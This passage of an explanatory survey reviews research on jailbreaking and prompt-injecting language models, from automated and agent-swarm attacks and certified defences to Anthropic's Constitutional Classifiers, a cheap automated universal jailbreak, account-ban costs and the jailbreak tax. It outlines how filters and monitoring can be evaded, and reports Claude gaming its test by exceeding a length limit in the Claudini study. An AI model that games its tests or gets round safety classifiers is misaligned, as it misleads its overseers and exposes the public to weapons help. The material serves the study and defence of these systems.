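The twelve defences do not include systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these out because their attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups for protecting secrets with more than 20,000 attacks from an AI system that learned from its failures. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only one that leaked nothing, over 15,000 attacks, used a filter in ordinary program code to check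 each reply before the user saw it. Such a filter can look for a known password, but there is no equally simple check for dangerous advice in general.

### People compared with automated search

People and the search attack attempted 29 of the same scenarios. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

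The contest also recorded the share of human submissions that worked with and without each defence. Contestants broke MELON, but it cut their success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on from 11.1% to 0.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 6 attempts for even odds of success without MELON and about 170 with it.

Other results from the contest are harder to interpret. Submissions to Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without PromptGuard and 23.8% of the time with it, and several other defences also seemed to help the attackers. Since a filter can hardly make a model easier to attack, contestants probably reused texts that had already worked on the undefended version, or the more skilled contestants made a larger share of the attempts on the defended one.

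### The dispute over how to measure robustness

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came out eight months before *The Attacker Moves Second* and shares two authors with it. The earlier paper is more pessimistic, arguing that another decade of work on attacks and defences may bring little real progress. A harmful answer has no formal definition, unlike a wrong label, and researchers have no agreed limit for jailbreaks like the one they use for changes to an image. Developers of closed models also patch them without announcement, so two research groups may not be testing the same system.

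Using a language model as the judge adds another problem. A developer could use the test's judge as a filter and block every answer it labels harmful. This defence would get a perfect score even if the judge missed many harmful answers.

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that a check used in image research does not work for language models. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always fool a classifier, so if an unlimited attack fails, the attack must be faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limits and no defence, so a failed attack is weak evidence about the target. Image researchers also have AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. According to *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks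 Are All You Need* (2026), researchers still have no equivalent for testing jailbreak defences.

Some flaws in these tests would remain even with stronger attacks. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows that a defence's score can depend on what it can read during the test. With the same attack, prompts, defence and judge, the defence gave a significant benefit in either three of four test conditions or none, depending on which text the testers put in one of its internal fields.

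Rando and colleagues also consider objections to their view. One is that language models raise real security problems, whereas tiny pixel changes were always an artificial exercise, so harder questions are a sign of a maturing field. Another is that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this is probably true of typical attacks but see almost no improvement against the strongest ones. They recommend that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding work on narrow problems with exact definitions of success.

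### AI agents that design attacks

Designing an adaptive attack used to take an expert's time, which is one reason developers tested their defences against fixed lists of attacks instead. The AI agents in *Claudini* did much of this design work, starting from 33 published gradient attacks. They developed some of their new attacks on small models unrelated to Meta SecAlign. The best of these forced the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign to output a chosen word in all 50 test cases. The strongest published attack succeeded in 82% of cases, even with automatically tuned settings.

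The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. Late in one run, Claude began to game the test, for instance by exceeding the length limit. This improved its score in development but not its results on new requests. The attacks also need access to the target model's weights. Still, the study argues that nobody should believe a defence is robust unless it survives attacks like these.

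In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents search for injections together and share notes. An attack counts as a success only if the target calls one particular tool, unrelated to the user's task, with almost exactly the right inputs. This definition is exact enough that the test needs no judge. The targets were four of Google's closed Gemini models, without the separate defences that Google adds around them, and three open-weight models. Each cell below gives the share of 100 scenarios in which the target resisted the first 150 attempts.

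| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 6% | 3% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66% of scenarios when it was attacked by itself with the full budget of 320 attempts, though it had appeared unbreakable against other attackers. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in only 1% under the same budget, which counts against the view that resistance to the strongest attacks has barely improved. The ranking of targets hardly changed between attackers, which supports the idea that some models are harder to attack in general. That evidence would be stronger if the attackers had used unrelated methods, but they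 differed only in the model that ran the agents.

A published adaptive attack can go out of date, just as a fixed list does. On AgentDojo, with Google's added defences in place, an attack from a public toolkit broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2 of 80 scenarios. The agents, running on GLM-5.3, broke it in 6 with at most 25 queries each. Kurakin and colleagues also report that texts from a large public contest now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They suggest that human red-teaming may be nearing its limit, but reused texts are a fixed list, so the low rate does not show how well the same people could attack the new models.

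Attackers also improve with practice. In the main tests, the agents started with a fixed set of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. When agents running on Gemini 4 Argon instead started with no strategies and saved each one that worked for later scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 34% to 5%.

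## What can be proved about resistance to crafted inputs

A proof can rule out even attacks that nobody has tried yet, but only for the inputs it covers. A robustness guarantee, or certificate, is a proof that no change from a stated set can alter the outcome:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x),

where f is the system's decision, x is the original input and S(x) is the set of altered inputs open to the attacker. This gives a lower bound on an attack's difficulty, because the attacker has to do something outside the set. That may take a lot of effort or almost none.

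### Erase-and-check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence against suffix attacks such as GCG. Their method, erase-and-check, removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. A filter labels the full prompt and each shortened version as harmful or safe, and the method blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

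Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of six tokens and d is ten. Removing six tokens leaves the original request, word for word. If the filter flags that request on its own, the defence blocks the attack whatever the suffix contains. For any suffix a of at most d tokens, therefore,

P(erase-and-check flags x + a) ≥ P(filter flags x).

Calculating the guarantee only requires testing the filter on plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues guaranteed detection of 92% of requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and of all 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. Without this procedure, GCG suffixes of just 12 tokens got every harmful request past the DistilBERT filter.

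The computation this defence needs depends on where the attacker may add tokens. A suffix of up to 20 tokens requires 21 runs of the filter. If the attacker can insert a block of up to d tokens anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, the number of runs grows roughly as n × d. If the added tokens can be scattered, the defence has to try removing every subset of up to d tokens. A 14-token request with 20 scattered additions produces about 15 billion shortened prompts to check. In tests with DistilBERT, the average time per prompt rose from 0.3 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six.

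Running the filter more times also creates more chances of a false alarm. Removing one word from "How do I build a bomb shelter" leaves a request that any good filter should flag. Both filters still passed at least 97% of harmless prompts in the suffix tests, but those were short questions on subjects such as Halloween and solar energy. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts. This method caught over 90% of GCG attacks, but it has no guarantee.

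The proof applies only if the prompt contains the original request intact and the filter recognises it. A reworded request does not contain the original, so an attacker can keep trying new wordings until the filter misses one. The guarantee therefore covers an attack that takes minutes of computation but not rewording, which took a member of Zou and colleagues' team 30 seconds per request.

### Voting over random copies

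Random smoothing, a method from image recognition, can cover some replaced words as well as added ones. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and takes the majority verdict. For text, one can delete most of the tokens at random. If the attacker has changed r of a prompt's n tokens and each copy keeps k tokens, the share of copies that contain none of the changed tokens is

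q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. The attack has no effect on these copies, so it can change at most a share 1 − q of the votes. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each copy keeps 20. If the attacker changes three tokens, q is 51%, and a vote that was unanimous before the attack keeps its majority. If the attacker changes four, q falls to 40% and the guarantee no longer holds. Keeping fewer tokens would protect against more changes, but the model would find it harder to tell what the user asked.

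There are usually too many possible copies to run them all, so the defender estimates the vote from a sample. The guarantee then holds with, say, 99.9% confidence rather than with certainty. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened prompts can cover suffixes at most half as long as those erase-and-check covers. Erase-and-check needs only one alarm to flag a prompt, which works because attackers want harmful prompts to look safe and have little reason to make safe prompts look harmful.

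Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, applied smoothing to Llama 3 and trained the model to cope with missing words. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% was measured in tests rather than proved. The proof covers only attacks that change a limited number of tokens, which excludes requests rewritten from scratch. Smoothing doesn't require access to the model's weights, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a version for closed models.

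### How long a prompt has to be

Other theorems set limits on defences. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, come closest to a formal version of the principle that robust models are harder to attack. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

The weight α is the share of the bad component before the model has read a prompt, and safety training makes it smaller. A prompt s changes the odds between the components by Bayes' rule:

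new odds = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

The attacker therefore writes sentences that the bad component would be much more likely to produce than the good one. If each sentence multiplies the odds by at least e^β on average, there is a prompt of

n = (1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences that brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad component's level or worse, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here log(1/α) measures how well training has suppressed the behaviour, and β measures how easy the two components are to tell apart.

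For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and that β is between 5 and 20. At the lower end of both ranges, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 66 million, but fewer than four sentences raise that weight to one half.

Better suppression raises n only slowly. Making the behaviour ten times rarer adds 2.3/β sentences, which is less than half a sentence when β is 5. An attacker who simply repeats a request, however, would need about ten times as many tries. The same training can thus defend well against repetition but poorly against a tailored prompt. Generating many answers and choosing the best-behaved one does not help much either. Choosing from 1,000 answers adds 1.4 sentences when β is 5, and requires the developer to generate 1,000 times as much text.

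The theorem gives a prompt length that is enough for an attack to succeed, but Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that shorter prompts may also work, so it does not prove that better-trained models are harder to attack. Training may also make bad behaviour more distinct (raising β) as it makes it rarer (lowering α), in which case the prompt needed might not get any longer. They leave this as a conjecture, but in their tests β was about five times as large for a chat model as for the same model before safety training.

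The theorem also makes strong assumptions. Any model can be written as a mixture, but the theorem requires a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good component however long the prompt gets. A model that occasionally produces dangerous text but has learned to stop whenever a prompt leads towards it might not contain such a component. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, whereas useful instructions for a crime usually take many.

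Nobody can extract the true components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable as a substitute. They then used its sentences as prompts for the ordinary chat version. From the two models' predictions, they estimated that about three sentences would make the chat model disagreeable, and it took roughly that many. Adding Llama's default safety instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

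This supports the proposed mechanism, but the two behaviours they tested, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, are easier to bring out than expert help with a weapon. They compared the chat model with its base version, but did not otherwise vary how strongly training had suppressed a behaviour and measure the effect on prompt length. Doing so would test the principle more directly.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

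To save money, developers often guard a model with a much smaller filter. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no such filter can catch every harmful prompt. One of them is Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of modern cryptography, and the proof relies on a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle. The person setting the puzzle multiplies two large secret primes to get a number n, and the solution is

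r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after squaring a number r t times in a row. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, cryptographers believe, has to do the squarings one after another, and more computers do not speed this up.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes many random choices between words. The attacker uses the hidden data, which looks random, to make those choices instead. The model recovers the data from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without enough time for t squarings cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

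The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that ChatGPT or Claude is one. Ball, Gluch and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. They also conclude that filtering harmful inputs without access to the model's internals is impossible in principle. This conclusion is stronger than their proof supports, because the proof does not rule out a filter that works for a particular model.

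In real systems, the model often has far more computing power than the filter, which is one of the theorem's conditions. A large model may understand an encoded request that a small filter cannot read. A developer can reduce this gap by paying for a larger filter.

A filter that reads the model's answers has more information to work with. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove a similar limit for these filters, even ones that run for longer than the model, but the limit matters only where harm is hard to recognise. Where harm is easy to recognise, they note, an output filter is trivial to build. A bomb recipe in plain English is fairly easy to recognise as harmful, while a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers, which is their example, is much harder. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) repeats the qualification about easily recognised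 harm when it restates the result.

### A bound on repeated sampling

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, proved a bound for attackers who try many prompts. In their attack, LIAR, a small and old language model called GPT-2 writes N different endings for a harmful request, and the attacker keeps the one that works best. The gap between this attack and the best possible one is at most

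KL / (N − 1),

where KL measures how far GPT-2's usual endings are from those of an ideal attacker. Doubling the number of tries therefore roughly halves the largest possible gap, without any training or access to the target's weights.

The bound is weak evidence that a model is easy to attack, because the proof measures the gap by how the chosen ending ranks among those GPT-2 might have written. If scores rarely tie, the average gap is about 1/N for any target, robust or not, but an ending near the top of the ranking can still fail. With 100 tries per request, LIAR succeeded on 97% of requests to Vicuna 7B and 6% of those to Llama 2. These rates are rough, since the test looked for stock refusal phrases in the first few dozen tokens of each answer.

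Beetham and colleagues also propose a measure of robustness called Safety-Net, which compares the endings that make a model most and least likely to begin its answer with "Sure". Models with a larger difference between the two tended to resist GCG and two other attacks better, although Pythia 7B had a fairly high score and was easy to break. The principle needs a measure like this, which can predict the success of attacks that weren't used to calculate it. But the theorem behind Safety-Net gives only an upper limit on a model's safety margin, so a model with a high limit may still have a small margin.

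### Defences that rewrite prompts

Some defences rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that such a defence cannot combine three properties: giving similar prompts similar rewrites, leaving every safe prompt unchanged and making every outcome safe. In a simple example, prompts lie along a line and their harm score rises smoothly from 0 to 1, with anything below 0.5 counting as safe. A defence with the first two properties leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged. Because it gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, and that prompt is not safe. A computer has checked the full proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics.

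One prompt exactly on the threshold is a minor failure. For a region of clearly unsafe prompts to get through, the harm score must rise more steeply near the threshold than the defence can lower it. Bhatt and colleagues report that two of the models they tested had an unsafe region, and that this condition held in both.

Few real systems meet all the theorem's conditions. Prompts consist of separate tokens, so there is no continuous path from one prompt to another. Bhatt and colleagues fill the gaps with imaginary points, but nobody can type these as prompts. They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a defence that makes everything safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This matters little if both prompts are harmful and the rewrite is a harmless message. The theorem does not cover safety training, filters that reject prompts or checks on the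 model's answers, so it leaves out most of the safeguards that companies use.

NIST has announced a broader result, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt. NIST concludes that developers need to keep monitoring and updating their systems. But proving that a successful prompt exists does not establish how long it would take to find, and none of these results gives a minimum search time for attacks on a real language model.

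## Anthropic's classifiers and the cost of getting past them

Since no theorem gives a minimum search time, developers can only estimate how long their safeguards would hold by letting people attack them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has done this several times with Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

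### Written rules and synthetic examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may and may not discuss. For example, Claude may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers used software to translate and paraphrase these examples and to rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. They added harmless questions from contractors to teach the classifiers what to let through. Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

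The examples trained two classifiers, which are themselves language models. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads Claude's answer as it appears and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off at the first token t for which

p(harmful | y₁ … y_t) > threshold.

A lower threshold stops more attacks but also interrupts more honest users.

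Anthropic built its classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, because making a weapon takes many steps. Someone without training would need detailed, correct answers at nearly every step and would have no easy way to check them.

### Paying people to break the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype in an invitation-only bounty programme. The 183 active participants had to get answers to ten questions about weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and none got all ten answers with one jailbreak. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, the best participant got six across all their jailbreaks.

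The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to release. In some of the most successful reports, participants exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. They reworded questions to sound innocent, or got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version of the classifiers that needed less computation and had a longer list of permitted subjects, and tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, but this increase was not statistically significant. Some of the jailbreaks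 were designed to get past classifiers, but all were static.

The classifiers seem to provide much more protection than Claude's own refusals do. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, a model without refusal training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and one with refusal training did so 14% of the time. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Even without classifiers the rates were low, probably because participants had often changed what the question meant.

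### The public test of February 2025

Anthropic then invited the public to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the classifiers in place. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part over a week, spending about 3,700 hours in more than 300,000 chats. They had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

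Anthropic judged that one of the four successful participants had found a fully universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's jailbreak borderline, because it needed changes for some questions and the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer. During the test, Anthropic had offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

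The 3,700 hours are the whole group's combined effort, an average of 11 hours per person, not the time the winner needed. They are also a poor estimate of the average effort per universal jailbreak, because the group found only one. If such discoveries occur at random at a steady rate, a 95% confidence interval for the average effort per jailbreak runs from under 700 hours to well over 100,000.

Anthropic points out two ways the test was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

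### What the 2026 version changes

One of the original classifiers read only the prompt and the other read only the answer. An answer can look harmless without the question, and more training alone might not fix this weakness. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This needed 50% more computation than the pair, so they looked for ways to reduce the computation.

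Anthropic first added a small classifier that screens all conversations and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A false alarm at this stage uses a little more computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so the small classifier can have a very low threshold for flagging conversations.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a formula that computes a weighted sum of Claude's own activations as it writes. Claude produces these activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. When the probe's score is high, a larger classifier also reads the conversation, and the system combines their scores:

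final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining them works better than using either alone, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers try to get each version to answer eight questions about weapons. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk flaw if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table gives each version's computation as a percentage of what the original pair needed.

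| Version | High-risk flaws | Queries by red-teamers | Flaws per million queries | Computation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

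The savings in computation are large and clear. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final version's extra computation at about 1% of what Claude Opus 4 itself needs. Refusals fell by only about a third compared with the original design as rebuilt for the new tests. The page reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper's system and a different sample.

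The evidence on robustness is weaker. The three newer versions together had 8 flaws in almost a million queries, less than half the rate of the original design, so reading both sides of the conversation probably helps. However, the table does not show that the final version is more robust than the exchange classifier. The final version had one flaw in 198,000 queries, compared with an expected 1.8 at the exchange classifier's rate, and that difference could easily be luck. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

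Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk flaw, which took the person who found it only 30 hours, and no universal jailbreaks. Participants in the previous version's bounty test found no universal jailbreaks either, but experts outside the programme later found some for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### What protects current Claude models

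The filters on Anthropic's strongest public models now cover more subjects. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers for biology, hacking and the development of advanced AI models, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the blogger TheZvi. When a classifier flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* estimates that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session may contain many queries, but the new filters seem to affect far more honest users.

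*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted its classifiers in August to block about 85% fewer biology requests, while still blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for hacking because the model was better at it, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for that model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in late November so that its safety measures could keep up.

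### Inventing, running, hiding and repeating an attack

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes an automated attack that found a universal jailbreak for Constitutional Classifiers using about 660,000 queries and $330. That low price can't be compared directly with the 3,700 hours of human effort, because the two figures measure different things.

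The $330 covered only running the attack. Inventing it took months of expert research, and even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it. This work costs much more than $330, mostly in wages, but an inventor pays for it only once and can then reuse the method or share it.

The automated attack is cheap to run because each query costs about a twentieth of a cent. The red-teamers who tested the final version of the classifiers sent about 114 queries an hour, and at that pace 660,000 queries would take almost 5,800 hours. A query limit could therefore stop an automated search while hardly inconveniencing a person.

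The $330 also leaves out the cost of being caught. The institute used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and says that an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated flags. Suppose an attack sends n queries at a price of q each, a share f of them are flagged, an operator closes an account after m flags, and a new account costs a. If the attack took I to invent, the total cost is roughly

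I + n × q + (n × f / m) × a.

Nobody has published f, m or a for this attack. In an invented example where half the queries are flagged, accounts close after 100 flags and a new account costs $5, the attacker needs 3,300 accounts. These cost $16,500, 50 times as much as the queries. The cost could be much higher if the operator can tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

For this reason, the institute recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many conversations rather than judging each one separately. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that could help with this. Claude rates each conversation for possible harm right after it responds and gives it a priority for human review. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially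 harmful, and 94% of those it rated high-priority. Since June 2026, the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

These rates measure how often Claude agrees with another classifier, which may itself be wrong. If 100 of a million conversations are dangerous, a false-positive rate of 1% would also produce about 10,000 false alarms, so a single flag is weak evidence. Counting flags by account is more informative. Someone with 500 harmless conversations would get about five flags, while an attacker running an automated search might get thousands. Some honest users, such as toxicologists, would still get more flags than average.

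A company has to keep records to find such patterns. TheZvi notes that Fable 5 users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

Monitoring works best while an attacker is still searching for a jailbreak, because the search triggers many flags. A finished jailbreak triggers few because it is designed to avoid the classifier. Until the company fixes the weakness, someone who gets the jailbreak from its inventor can avoid most of the work of inventing and running it, and most of the risk of being detected.

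A fix forces the attacker to do more work, and how much depends on what it stops. If it blocks only one jailbreak, the attacker has to find another. With an automated method, that may take just one more run. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports one such fix, a new classifier that blocked a reported bypass of Fable 5 in over 99% of cases. If a fix defeats the method used to find jailbreaks, the attacker has to invent a new one. The institute warns that better classifiers alone may not defeat its method. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added measures against it, and the institute is helping to test them.

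The classifiers' record with human red-teamers thus did not predict how cheaply an automated attack could run. It may have been a better guide to how hard such an attack was to invent, since the institute knew of no earlier one that had succeeded against them. The institute also acknowledges that Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, who would struggle to build such an attack. The classifiers may still be a serious obstacle for them. But most of the difficulty comes from the classifiers and account bans, rather than from the main model's refusals. The institute got past those refusals with a simple human-written jailbreak, and says that such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

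### The jailbreak tax

Getting an answer is not the same as getting a good one. Many jailbreaks disguise the request or make the model answer in an unusual form, which can distract it from the problem. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss of quality its name. It is usually measured as

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy.

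Nobody can safely check whether instructions for a bomb work, so Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as maths and biology. They then jailbroke the models and checked whether the answers were correct. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals in maths, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. The drop varied greatly between attacks and was largest for rewriting attacks such as PAIR, perhaps partly because rewriting changes the question the attacker wanted answered.

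Cunningham and colleagues measured how much Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell under two jailbreaks of the kind that had got past the original classifiers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the model normally scored 74.2%. It scored 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under the other, which is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, mostly with biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

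Much of the difference comes from how well each model could read the disguised question. Haiku often failed to decode it, while the stronger models could decode it and still had enough capacity left to solve the problem. Losses were generally larger with longer and more complicated jailbreaks, and on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but 12.0% on a test that mostly required recalling facts. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on an agentic task, which required a series of actions.

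An average over 28 jailbreaks can mislead, however, because most of them no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, and an attacker cares about how much accuracy the model loses with those that do. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology prompts on three guarded models. Some complicated jailbreaks evaded the classifier for 52% to 92% of the prompts but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The UK institute's automated attack evaded it for 92% to 100% and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. On Opus 4.6 at its longest thinking time, the loss was 2%. Versions that evaded the classifier more successfully did not reduce accuracy further. The test covered only the classifier, so it does not show whether Anthropic would have noticed the attack and closed the account.

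Even a small tax can matter in a long project. Sharma and colleagues model making a weapon as a series of independent steps, each of which needs a good answer. Over 20 steps, a tax of 33.1% on each reduces the chance of getting every answer right to 0.03% of what it would be without the tax. A tax of 7.7% reduces it to 20%, and a tax of 2% to 67%. An attacker who can check answers or ask again would lose less.

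Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe to release. They tested only Claude models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, so the losses may differ for other models or for dangerous questions. But if the trend continues, successful jailbreaks will be more useful on more capable models, even if the classifiers are just as hard to get past.

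## Hours of expert work in the UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which found the $330 attack on Anthropic's classifiers, usually measures difficulty in hours of expert work. Its red team records how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak for a system. A jailbreak counts only if the jailbroken system's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

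AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. In both tests, the red team sought help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert broke the first system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second took over seven hours and a new universal jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

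The 10 minutes covered finding and applying a published attack, while the seven hours included inventing a new one. If nobody had published the first attack, the first system might also have taken hours to break. The second system was still probably better protected, since the expert is unlikely to have spent seven hours on a new attack if a public one had worked.

In its press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government calls the change a 40-fold improvement between model generations. But AISI does not name the two systems or say whether the same company made both. For this pair, it measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, not whether the answers were correct, and it warns that compliance may be a poor guide to risk.

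### Subject, developer and access

The hours needed also vary widely within a single model and between models of about the same age. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, gave rough figures for both in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
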